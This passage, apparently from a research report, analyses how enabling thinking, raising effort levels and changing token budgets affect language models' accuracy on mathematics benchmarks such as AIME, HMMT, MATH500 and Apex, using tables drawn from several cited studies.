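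| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 89.8 → 98.0 (8.2) | 32.8 → 80.4 (47.6) | 21.6 → 70.9 (49.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6 → 97.2 (8.6) | 31.0 → 81.4 (50.4) | 20.2 → 72.9 (52.7) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 91.2 → 98.0 (6.8) | 40.1 → 85.7 (45.6) | 24.7 → 81.5 (56.8) |

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained more on MATH500 than on either AIME exam, where it fails most problems even when it thinks. The largest, with 235 billion, gained eight times as much on AIME 2025 as on MATH500, where it solves nearly every problem even without thinking.

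A simple model makes the pattern clearer. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Suppose that thinking multiplies these odds by 20 on every problem:

odds with thinking on = 20 × odds with thinking off

| Accuracy off | Accuracy on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95.2% | 99.8% | 4.5 |
| 50.0% | 95.2% | 45.2 |
| 18.3% | 81.7% | 63.5 |
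| 4.8% | 50.0% | 45.2 |
| 0.2% | 4.8% | 4.5 |

The gain peaks where the accuracies with and without thinking add up to 100%. "Middle difficulty" is therefore slightly misleading, because the gain is largest on problems that the non-thinking mode usually fails and the thinking mode usually solves. V4-Pro fits this pattern on Apex Shortlist, where its two scores add up to 94.7% and its gain is the largest in the cross-model table. Qwen3-235B likewise gained most on AIME 2025, where its scores add up to 106.2%.

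However, the real multiplier isn't constant. For Qwen3-235B, thinking multiplied the odds by about 5 on MATH500, 9 on AIME 2024 and 13 on AIME 2025. For V4-Pro, the figures are 13 on IMOAnswerBench, 34 on HMMT, 58 on Apex Shortlist and 94 on Apex. By this measure, thinking helps more as the problems get harder, and the gain on Apex is smaller only because both scores are so low. The Apex figure is uncertain because it depends on a non-thinking score of 0.4%, and the 8K window would also lower scores most on problems that need long solutions. But the multiplier also rises in Qwen's results, where both modes had the same token cap.

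Test averages can also hide how the benefit of thinking varies with difficulty. If half of a test's problems were trivial and the other half impossible, both modes would score 50% and thinking would appear to add nothing. Finding the difficulty at which thinking helps most would require results for each problem.

Models that choose when to think behave broadly as these results suggest. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) trained a model to pick its own mode. The model skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of MATH500 questions, thought more often on AIME, and within MATH500 thought more as difficulty rose. Its non-thinking answers were more accurate than its thinking ones, but it used non-thinking mode for the easier questions, so this comparison doesn't show that thinking reduced accuracy.

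### Models with no off setting

For the strongest closed models, evaluators can only report accuracy at a given effort level. The following scores date from January to July 2026. All of these models ran with thinking available, though some have an off setting.

| Model | Effort | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | Apex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | high | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 97% | 97% | 80% |
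| GPT-5.4 | xhigh | 99.2% | 97.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 98.3% | 94.7% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high or max | 96.7% | 96.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | medium | 93.3% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | high | 92.7% | – | – |

The figures for Fable 5, Terra and Sonnet 5 come from *The Price of Thinking*, those for GPT-5.5 from MathArena, and the rest from the DeepSeek and Moonshot reports. Newer models have since surpassed these. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that GPT-6 Astra had set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability.

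Even the effort labels are not fully reliable. DeepSeek and Moonshot list Claude Opus 4.6 at max effort, with scores on AIME, HMMT, Apex Shortlist and Apex that average 78.3%. MathArena reports the same average for the model at high effort. The averages for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also match, so these are probably the same test runs, with conflicting labels for Opus. Scores can also conflict. DeepSeek reports 81.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on IMOAnswerBench, while Moonshot reports 91.0%.

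Comparisons of two effort levels within one closed model are rarer, and the available ones are too small or too close together to show much. *The Price of Thinking* ran GPT-5.4-mini at low and high effort on five AIME problems. The model solved four at each level, and the high-effort answers cost four times as much.

In the study's main comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each AIME 2026 problem five times with effort set to high and five times with the setting left out. Anthropic documents high as the default, so the two conditions should have been the same. Accuracy was 92.7% in one and 91.3% in the other. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +4.7 points, so a gap of a few points between effort levels on this exam could be due to chance. Based on the study's interval for average cost, the difference in cost was larger than chance would explain, perhaps because the high-effort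 request always went first in each pair.

A low-to-high comparison also measures something different from an on/off comparison, because models can still think at low effort. Anthropic's models may skip thinking on simple tasks at that setting, but AIME problems are not simple. In the study's preliminary low-effort runs, Claude Sonnet still did hidden reasoning on two AIME 2026 problems, so its low-effort score can't be used as a score with thinking off.

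DeepSeek-V4 shows how much such a comparison could miss, because it has an off mode as well as two thinking levels:

| Test | V4-Pro, off to High | V4-Pro, High to Max | V4-Flash, off to High | V4-Flash, High to Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 | +62.3 | +1.2 | +51.1 | +2.9 |
| IMOAnswerBench | +52.7 | +1.8 | +43.2 | +3.3 |
| Apex Shortlist | +76.3 | +4.7 | +62.8 | +13.6 |
| Apex | +27.0 | +10.9 | +18.1 | +13.9 |

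On HMMT, nearly all of V4-Pro's improvement came from turning thinking on, and raising the effort from High to Max added about one point. An evaluator who compared only High and Max could have concluded that reasoning hardly matters on HMMT. The extra effort matters most on Apex, where V4-Flash gained almost as much from High to Max as from off to High.

DeepSeek trained Max with weaker penalties for long responses than High, gave it a window of 384K tokens, and added a special system prompt. For V4-Pro at Max, DeepSeek also changed the usual mathematics prompt to ask for a rigorous proof of the answer. Closed models may divide effort levels differently, so DeepSeek's High may be well above another company's low.

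### Tests that are now too easy

HMMT shows a large gain from turning on thinking in V4-Pro, which scores 31.7% without it and close to the maximum with it. The exam is nearly useless for comparing High with Max, though, because High is already within 6 points of the maximum.

GSM8K and MATH500 are too easy to measure what turning thinking on adds in capable models, though they remain informative for models as small as Qwen3-0.6B. AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 are too easy for comparing effort levels in the best closed models. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes final-answer competitions as saturated for the top models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) makes the same point about classic reasoning tests. Claude Fable 5 answered 30 out of 30 problems correctly, which leaves no room to measure what a higher effort level would add, although the 95% interval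 for its accuracy extends down to 88%.

Apex Shortlist was close to saturation by May 2026, with GPT-5.5 at 94%. Apex had more room for improvement at 80%, but it has only 12 problems, so its scores are rough estimates. Research-level sets are larger. MathArena's ArXivMath has 103 final-answer questions from recent papers, and the best score in May was 74%. The hardest of the newer tests is Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, announced in September 2026. It has 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's lists that were still open in August, and a model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. It might show a difference between effort levels, but if a model solved none of the problems at either level, the result would not measure the value of thinking.

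### When the non-thinking mode writes more

Leakage also narrows the on/off gap. Comparing each mode with an immediate answer shows how:

measured gap = gain from thinking − gain from visible working

The accuracy gap between thinking on and thinking off is the gain from thinking minus the gain from visible working, with both gains measured from the score for immediate answers. Suppose a model scores 10% when it answers immediately and 80% with thinking on. If short visible working raises its score with thinking off to 30%, the gap is 50 points. If a later version writes longer visible working and reaches 65% with thinking off, the gap shrinks to 15 points, even though the scores for immediate answers and for thinking on haven't changed.

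In Qwen's tests, thinking added 49 points to the original 4B hybrid model's AIME 2024 score. The gap falls to about 10 points if the hybrid's non-thinking mode is replaced with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which writes out long visible working and scored 63.3%. This is only an illustration, because the two models have different weights.

Non-thinking modes may also be getting better at mathematics for reasons other than longer responses. In Qwen's tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.6% on MATH500 and 9.1% on AIME 2024, while Qwen3-8B with thinking off scored 87.4% and 29.1%. Wang and colleagues found in *Path-Lock Expert* that Qwen3-8B's responses were about 1.5 times as long as the older model's on MATH500 and 2.7 times as long on AIME. Better mathematical knowledge therefore probably explains part of the improvement on MATH500, but the improvement on AIME is harder to attribute to knowledge.

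Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's general capability index, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. But the index covers much more than mathematics, and a "non-reasoning" model may still reason in its visible answer.

To test whether a newer generation of a model is better at answering without written working, an evaluator would have to limit visible text. The evaluator could require the final answer immediately, or cap both generations at the same few hundred tokens and count unfinished answers separately. Higher accuracy under those conditions would mean that the newer model does more within each step or starts with more knowledge.

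The gap between thinking and non-thinking modes has not narrowed everywhere. V4-Pro's 62-point gain on HMMT in 2026 is larger than any gain in Qwen's 2025 AIME results. Part of that gain may come from the evaluation setup, because DeepSeek's 8K window limited how much the non-thinking mode could write.

### Added ability or extra tokens?

Some evidence that thinking adds ability comes from problems that the non-thinking mode almost never solves. V4-Pro's score on Apex Shortlist rose from 9% to 86% with thinking on, which is hard to explain as slightly more careful versions of the same answers. How the model uses its tokens seems to matter too. In *Path-Lock Expert*, the hybrid Qwen3-4B wrote about three quarters as much on AIME 2024 with thinking off as with it on, yet its non-thinking score was some 50 points below the thinking score that Qwen reports. If the number of tokens alone produced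 the gain, the two scores should be much closer. The non-thinking length is uncertain, however, because *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found a much lower figure for that mode.

Thinking may improve accuracy partly by helping models correct their mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from errors 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as instruct models on reasoning-heavy tests. These were separate models, not two modes of the same model. As the paper's title suggests, a behaviour more common in thinking models doesn't necessarily predict a correct answer.

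On one AIME 2026 problem in *The Price of Thinking*, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same wrong answer five times when the request left out the effort setting, and each answer cost less than a tenth of a cent. With effort set to high, it gave more of these cheap wrong answers and one correct answer that cost about 600 times as much. The problem was chosen after the results were known, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. It also shows that Sonnet 5 can answer an AIME problem with hardly any reasoning when left to decide how much to use. Across the whole exam, it used no thinking tokens in about 6% of its responses.

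The opposing argument is that thinking helps mainly because the model generates more tokens, which it could also do in its visible answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved most of AIME 2024 without a thinking block. In DeepSeek's tests, the thinking mode had an output limit 16 times that of the non-thinking mode, so the two were not compared at equal output lengths.

A non-thinking mode could also use extra tokens on repeated attempts. If it has a 10% chance of solving a problem, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being right at least once. Someone still has to pick out the correct answer, and a majority vote won't do so if a wrong answer is more common. An average accuracy of 10% could also mean that the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't help.

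In Qwen's training experiments, an early version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to imitate its teachers' responses solved 55.0% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt and 90.0% in at least one of 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but left the 64-attempt figure unchanged, so here it made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The distillation method that Qwen chose instead raised both figures, with the 64-attempt figure reaching 93.3%. All of these results are for thinking mode, so they don't show how many problems the model would solve in 64 non-thinking attempts.

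Running a model repeatedly has limits on harder problems. In 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times on FrontierMath to check whether the share of problems solved at least once would keep rising towards 100%. It concluded in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that much of the test was beyond the models of the time. The 70% ceiling was probably too low, because Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the problems, and a correct answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong.

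Both cases hold, but for different comparisons. For a given set of weights, the toggle does more than lengthen the response, because training has taught the model to search and check its work in one mode and to be brief in the other. A developer who trains a new model can move much of that behaviour into the visible answer, as Qwen did with its Instruct version. A direct test would give both modes of one hybrid model the same large token budget, then compare responses of similar length on the same problems. Any large gap that remained would have to come from how the model reasons in each mode.

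## How accuracy depends on the amount of reasoning

More reasoning raises accuracy up to a point, after which extra tokens add little and sometimes lower it. That point comes earlier on easy problems than on hard ones. It also varies so much between models that a token limit that suits one can greatly reduce another's accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from open models, because researchers usually have to stop a model partway through its thinking block and see what it would answer.

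### What the extra tokens do

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, print a model's full response to an AIME 2024 problem. Two numbers x and y are both greater than 1. The logarithm of yˣ to base x is 10, and so is the logarithm of x⁴ʸ to base y. The task is to find xy. If a stands for the logarithm of y to base x, the conditions become:

x × a = 10
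4y / a = 10

Multiplying the two equations gives 4xy = 100, so xy = 25.

The model took 6,099 tokens. It wrote down x = 10/a and y = 5a/2, and soon used them to get y = 25/x and a product of 25. It then tried x = y = 5, but rejected that guess because the first logarithm came out as 5 instead of 10. Next it searched numerically for the value of a, narrowed it down to about 6.524, and got a product of roughly 25. At the end, it combined the two equations and confirmed that the product was exactly 25. Storing intermediate results had produced the answer early on, and the long series of checks and other approaches that followed did not change it.

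Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *First Try Matters* that reasoning models rarely change their answer after first reaching one. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five mathematics sets, then had a language model mark every place where a candidate answer appeared. More than 90% of the passages after the first candidate left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

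On hard problems, thinking improves accuracy far more than rechecking the first candidate answer does, so most of the benefit must come before that answer. The earlier reasoning can also include failed approaches and backtracking, which Kang and colleagues don't count as reflection. Their result therefore shows that rechecking a finished answer rarely helps, but not how much backtracking helps the model reach one. The models also rechecked more on MATH500 than on AIME, where checking would seem more useful.

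Long checks do seem valuable as training material. The same team made six versions of a set of correct solutions, cutting them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. It then trained two models on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Later corrections accounted for only 0.3 points of that gain, and the rest came from getting the first answer right more often.

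In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer each of 300 competition problems 16 times. They compared responses to the same problem, which removes the effect of hard problems needing longer answers. For most models, shorter responses and those with less rereading and checking were more often correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, as its responses with more checking were more often correct in mathematics.

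Those correlations don't prove that length causes errors, since a model writes more when it is stuck. The share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted errors better than length did, and the team also tested its effect experimentally. Accuracy rose by up to 10% when the team sampled 64 responses to each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps. Deleting an abandoned attempt from a failing response also made a correct answer substantially more likely. A plausible reason is that the model reads all its earlier text at every step, so a failed idea keeps influencing its output even after it is abandoned.

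### Accuracy against the thinking budget

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* plots the accuracy of Qwen3-235B-A22B against its thinking budget on four tests in mathematics, coding and science. Accuracy rises smoothly as the budget grows, and the Qwen team expected further gains beyond 32K tokens of output.

Average accuracy can rise smoothly with the amount of reasoning even if accuracy on each problem jumps suddenly. A model often can't get the right answer until it reaches a decisive step. Because that step comes after a different amount of reasoning on each problem, averaging the jumps would give a gradual curve.

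*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a blunter way to enforce a thinking budget than Qwen's, which inserts a sentence telling the model to answer. When the model reaches the limit, the software sets the score of every token except the closing tag to minus infinity, so the model has to end its thinking block. The smallest sufficient budget was 256 tokens on both GSM8K and MATH500, although the range of uncertainty on MATH500 extended to 4,096. The paper lists no sufficient budget for AIME. The tested setup was fairly weak and solved only 62.5% of the MATH500 sample with no limit. A thinking budget also does not limit the visible answer, so a model with 256 thinking tokens can still work through the problem after the block closes.

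*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives scores for recent and larger models at two token limits. The second column shows how many tokens each model used on AIME at the higher limit.

| Model | Average AIME tokens at 32K | AIME, 16K → 32K | MATH, 16K → 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8,332 | 93.3% → 93.3% | 98.6% → 98.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 16,183 | 56.7% → 83.3% | 95.2% → 97.8% |
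| GLM-Air-106B | 20,859 | 40.0% → 83.3% | 90.4% → 97.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 25,812 | 10.0% → 56.7% | 80.4% → 96.2% |

Doubling the token limit from 16K to 32K did not change Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on AIME, but it raised Qwen-3.6-Plus's from 10% to 56.7%. Models that normally write more lost more accuracy at 16K. Qwen-3.6-Plus averaged 15,472 tokens at that limit, so its 10% mostly reflects unfinished solutions. Its 56.7% at 32K is probably too low for the same reason. A steep rise in accuracy with the token limit can therefore reflect either a wordy model or one that makes good use of extra reasoning.

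The token limit also affects comparisons between training methods. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models at five limits from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. A method that trains models to use reasoning where it helps mostly matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning at tight limits. On AIME 2026, it led by about 4% with Qwen3-4B at a limit of 8,192 tokens. The advantage tended to shrink as the limit grew, though not for every model and test.

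### Where more reasoning stops helping

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, looked for the point in each response where the model could have stopped. They worked like this:

1. A model writes a complete thinking block.
2. Software divides the block into steps of about 256 tokens.
3. At the end of each step, the model answers 16 times using only the reasoning so far.
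4. The earliest point with the highest accuracy counts as the peak.

The team did this for 16 responses to every problem, using six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The AIME column combines the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams.

| Average over six models | AIME | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens after the peak | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy lost between the peak and the end | 4.9 points | 1.8 points |

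Over half of the thinking on AIME came after the model had reached its highest accuracy. Later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged, so they mainly wasted tokens. Accuracy fell most for the 7B model, by 9.8 points on AIME, and least for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, by 1.5 points.

Even these losses are probably overstated, because the method picks the peak in hindsight from noisy measurements. Suppose a model has a steady 50% chance of being right at all 33 stopping points in a response of average length. With 16 answers at each point, the highest score would be about 75% by chance, and the response would appear to lose 25 percentage points by the end. The error is much smaller when the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. In practice, nobody could stop at these peaks, because finding them requires knowing the correct answer.

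*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced a model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped before using its token budget, which ranged from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong ones to right ones. This happened at lower token counts on easier problems.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the same rise and fall in accuracy as mid-sized models reasoned for longer. It attributes the early gains to more varied answers, which are more likely to include a correct one, rather than to better reasoning. Spending the same number of tokens on several separate attempts and taking a majority vote worked better than extending a single attempt.

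Qwen's rising curve is consistent with these results because its thinking budget is an upper limit. If the model finishes before reaching the limit, raising the limit doesn't change the response. Adding "Wait" makes the model continue after it would have stopped, producing text unlike most of its training data. Models trained to reason for longer can benefit from the extra length, as DeepSeek-V4 did on the hardest problems when it moved from High to Max.

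### Comparing the modes at equal cost

A thinking response uses more tokens, so a fair comparison might give the non-thinking mode several attempts. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 11,395 tokens for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and 4,062 with it off. Three non-thinking attempts therefore cost 12,186 tokens, about 7% more than one thinking response. If each attempt has a 24% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the three is right is:

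1 − 0.76³ = 0.561, or about 56%

One thinking response scored 63.3%, so it comes out ahead even if someone could always pick out the right answer from the three.

In reality, the three attempts would do worse than 56%. The calculation assumes the same chance of success on every problem, which is the most favourable case for repeated attempts:

| How an average of 24% could arise | At least one of three correct |
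|---|---|
| 24% chance on every problem | 56% |
| 48% chance on half the problems, none on the rest | 43% |
| Certain success on 24% of the problems, none on the rest | 24% |

Without an answer key, the result would be lower still. If each attempt had a 24% chance of being correct on every problem, a majority vote over three attempts would reach at most about 28%, assuming that wrong answers never match and ties are broken at random.

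The evidence leans towards thinking but is inconclusive. The gap between 56% and 63% amounts to only about two of the thirty problems, and the thinking score alone has a standard error of roughly 9 points over a single run. The limit for the three attempts also depends heavily on the non-thinking score. If that score were 30% instead of 24%, the limit would rise to 66%, above the thinking score. Qwen's own results for the same model and exam, 29.1% and 76.0%, give a limit of 64% and a wider gap of 12 points, provided the response lengths were similar.

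On MATH500, four non-thinking responses fit within the compute used for one thinking response. Each has an 82.9% chance of success, so the same formula gives a limit of 99.9%, which is too high to rule out either mode.

Ma and colleagues skipped the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with no trained off mode, by filling its thinking block with a sentence stating that it had finished thinking. With a budget of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on AMC 2023, a contest easier than AIME, when it skipped reasoning and 28.9% when it thought normally. At around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking was more accurate on a single attempt, but skipping it was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in two or more attempts.

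The table shows results for many attempts per problem. "Any correct" is the accuracy with perfect selection, where a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. "Chosen" is the accuracy of the answer picked by a vote that gives more weight to confident responses.

| Test and token budget | Any correct, thinking | Any correct, block skipped | Chosen, thinking | Chosen, block skipped |
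|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.3% | 77.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 40.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 58.5% | 55.8% |

Skipping the thinking block looks much more accurate than it is in practice if a correct answer is selected whenever the model generates one. On AIME 2024, selecting answers by vote instead reduced its accuracy from 77% to 50%. With voting, the results with and without thinking differed by only one problem on each AIME exam, and thinking was more accurate on OlympiadBench. The two methods tied at 40.0% on AIME 2025 when the budget was raised to 4,000 tokens.

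The most important difference between these results and the calculation for Qwen3-8B is the token budget. Qwen3-8B used 11,395 tokens per AIME response when it could think freely, while Ma and colleagues stopped their model at 4,000 or fewer and made it answer at once, so it rarely had room to finish thinking. They also took many more than three attempts. Their printed examples use different instructions for the two modes, with careful step-by-step reasoning requested in the thinking prompt and an answer without any thinking process in the other. Zhang and colleagues later found that smaller models of the same family often resume reasoning after the "finished" sentence, which may have happened here too.

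In one of the paper's headline comparisons, skipping the thinking block and voting over parallel attempts scored 55.8% on OlympiadBench, compared with 54.1% for a single unrestricted thinking response, and cut the waiting time to a ninth. If the vote included 16 attempts, the largest number tested on that benchmark, it could have used up to 1.8 times as many tokens in total as the single response.

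Short attempts have a clearer advantage when software can check the answer. In formal theorem proving, the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each attempt, so any correct proof among the attempts can be identified. On the MiniF2F set, repeated attempts without the thinking block solved 36.4% of the problems using about 190,000 tokens in total, compared with 34.8% and about 744,000 tokens for single responses with thinking.

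The thinking and non-thinking modes can use very different numbers of tokens under the same token cap. In *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3.5-27B was tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, with a cap of 512 tokens. It scored 95.5% with thinking off and 18.4% with thinking on, because a cap that low cuts off most thinking responses. Qwen3-8B did equally well in both modes once the cap was high enough, but it used about five times as many tokens with thinking on (an average of 744, compared with 153 with it off).

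Studies also disagree about whether to use tokens on one long response or several shorter ones. *L1* (2025), which trained models to reason to a requested length, found that voting over several responses was almost always worse than one longer response with the same total number of tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* found the opposite, but it lengthened responses by repeatedly prompting the model to keep thinking. Longer responses seem to help more when the model has been trained to reason to a given length.

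### Letting the system choose the mode

If thinking improves accuracy on AIME but not on GSM8K, a system that turns thinking on or off for each problem could use fewer tokens without losing accuracy. HRBench, published by Ning and colleagues in May 2026, compares three ways of making that choice. It tests six models, ranging from 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on MATH500, AIME 2025, one science set and two coding sets.

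- By prompt: a system prompt tells the model to think briefly or not at all on simple problems and thoroughly on complex ones.
- By router: the model first judges the difficulty in a short call with thinking off or at low effort, and software then runs the problem in the mode it picked.
- By escalation: the model starts with thinking off and changes to thinking if it shows signs of uncertainty.

The paper defines escalation as a switch partway through an answer. In its implementation, however, the model finishes the non-thinking answer, which is then checked for words such as "wait" or for tokens the model generated with low confidence. If there are enough of them, the model redoes the whole problem with thinking on, and the compute total includes both runs.

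The table gives average accuracy over the five tests, with average tokens in brackets. Escalation here uses the model's uncertainty about tokens.

| Choice of mode | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-20B | Seed-OSS-36B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 11.8% (26.6K) | 40.9% (16.4K) | 36.4% (19.7K) | 51.5% (13.5K) | 67.4% (3.2K) | 73.9% (8.9K) |
| Never think | 18.7% (14.0K) | 42.4% (5.5K) | 24.5% (0.8K) | 27.0% (0.9K) | 63.7% (1.7K) | 72.3% (2.4K) |
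| By prompt | 13.2% (29.2K) | 47.6% (12.4K) | 32.9% (4.0K) | 46.3% (8.2K) | 74.7% (3.3K) | 80.8% (7.4K) |
| By router | 14.0% (24.7K) | 44.1% (14.3K) | 29.2% (9.1K) | 39.2% (7.4K) | 68.9% (2.7K) | 77.8% (7.4K) |
| By escalation | 14.1% (35.3K) | 45.8% (21.2K) | 36.8% (20.4K) | 43.9% (10.0K) | 75.8% (4.2K) | 74.5% (10.3K) |

Each average for Qwen3.5-9B is 10 points lower than the mean of the five test scores in the same paper. This error is the same for every method, so it doesn't change how the methods rank.

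Leakage explains much of the difference between models. In the "never think" condition, gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on average and scored 12 and 25 points lower, respectively, than with thinking always on. The other four models wrote between 1,700 and 14,000 tokens. Two of these lost less than 4 points, and the other two, both Qwen models, scored higher with thinking off.

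Ning and colleagues conclude that using a prompt to decide whether to think consistently improves accuracy and saves tokens. Their table supports this for Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5. For gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, the prompt saved tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 5.2 points, respectively, compared with always thinking. For Qwen3.5-2B, it used more tokens than always thinking.

The team also reran published methods on Qwen3.5-9B, which shows what the same model achieves at very different costs:

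| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Draft: thinking off, at most five words per step | 26.7%, 4.5K tokens | 73.8%, 0.9K tokens |
| Sketch-of-Thought: thinking off, terse notes | 43.3%, 3.8K | 82.0%, 0.9K |
| Thinking off | 53.3%, 12.8K | 86.8%, 1.7K |
| Choice by prompt | 80.0%, 20.2K | 85.4%, 6.5K |
| Choice by router | 73.3%, 22.4K | 85.8%, 6.2K |
| Thinking on | 70.0%, 23.1K | 85.0%, 9.1K |
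| Choice by escalation | 63.3%, 32.7K | 84.8%, 11.1K |
| RASC: up to eight thinking responses, scored for agreement | 83.3%, 131.7K | 89.2%, 42.5K |

On AIME, accuracy rises steeply up to about 20,000 tokens. Beyond that point, RASC uses more than six times as many tokens as choosing by prompt but solves only one more problem. On MATH500, the ordinary non-thinking mode uses 1,700 tokens and scores within 2.4 points of the best result.

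Turning thinking on raised the AIME score by 16.7 points, or five problems, but lowered the MATH500 score from 86.8% to 85.0%. The MATH500 drop is nine problems out of 500, which is less than one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent, so it may be due to chance.

Truncation is another possible cause. The paper's appendix lists a cap of 32,768 tokens for every method but not the number of responses that reached it. The average of 9,100 tokens on MATH500 doesn't show how many did, because 50 responses at the cap and 450 averaging 6,500 tokens would produce the same average. Some results do hint at truncation. The 85.0% score is low for Qwen3.5-9B, since the older Qwen3-8B scored 92.8% on MATH500 with thinking on in Wang and colleagues' test. Qwen3.5-2B averaged 26,600 tokens over the five tests when it always thought, which suggests that many of its responses reached the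 cap.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* found that Qwen3.5-4B sometimes never stops reasoning in thinking mode, while larger models in the family ended their reasoning much more reliably. It suggests that the smallest models may have had too little reinforcement learning on their own output. If Qwen3.5-9B has the same fault, truncation could explain the MATH500 reversal, but confirming this would require counting the responses that reached the length limit.

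The escalation result on AIME gives a rough idea of how noisy these scores are. All 30 problems triggered a second run with thinking on, and the software always chose the most likely token, so the score should have matched the 70.0% for thinking on. It was 63.3%, two problems lower. Choosing by prompt beat always thinking by ten points, which is only three problems.

Training Qwen3.5-9B to choose its mode mainly reduced token use and changed average accuracy by no more than about two points. Reinforcement learning had the largest effect on the router, cutting its average token use on AIME from 22,400 to 7,100 while accuracy stayed at 73.3%. Both ordinary modes average more than 7,100 tokens on AIME, so the router probably often chose a third option, thinking with a budget of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

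Other projects build the choice into the model. Thinkless, from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to begin each response with a token that selects either a short answer or long reasoning. Large hybrid-reasoning models, also from 2025, are first fine-tuned on both kinds of response and then trained with reinforcement learning to choose the kind that suits each question. SABER trains a model with several levels of token budget, so users can choose from modes ranging from no thinking to deep thinking.

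Switching reasoning on or off has a lower maximum accuracy than controlling its length more finely. Guan and colleagues used their measurements to calculate the best possible accuracy at a given average token use for three kinds of system. Deciding when to stop within each response did best, followed by setting a token limit for each question, then choosing a mode for each question. This order follows from the definitions, since no thinking and full thinking are two of the possible token limits, and a shared limit is one way of choosing where each response stops. Separate responses to the same question differed by an average of 20 percentage points in how much of their thinking came after the peak, so no single limit suits them all. The published methods that the team tested fell short of the calculated maximum for their type.

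## Prompt wording with reasoning on and off

The wording of a prompt can also change how much a model reasons. With thinking off, adding a phrase such as "reason step by step" can raise accuracy a lot if the model would otherwise answer at once. The phrase usually helps little when thinking is on, because the model already produces that kind of working.

### Asking for steps with thinking off

By default, the prompts in many mathematics tests include an instruction to reason step by step. For AIME and HMMT problems, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the prompt "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}". The \boxed{} formatting command makes the answer easy for software to find. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) adds the same sentence for every thinking model it tests.

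*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models that have no thinking mode on GSM8K. It compared a plain prompt containing only the problem with a version in which the model's reply started with "Let's think step by step".

| Model | Plain prompt | With the phrase | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 |
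| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 |

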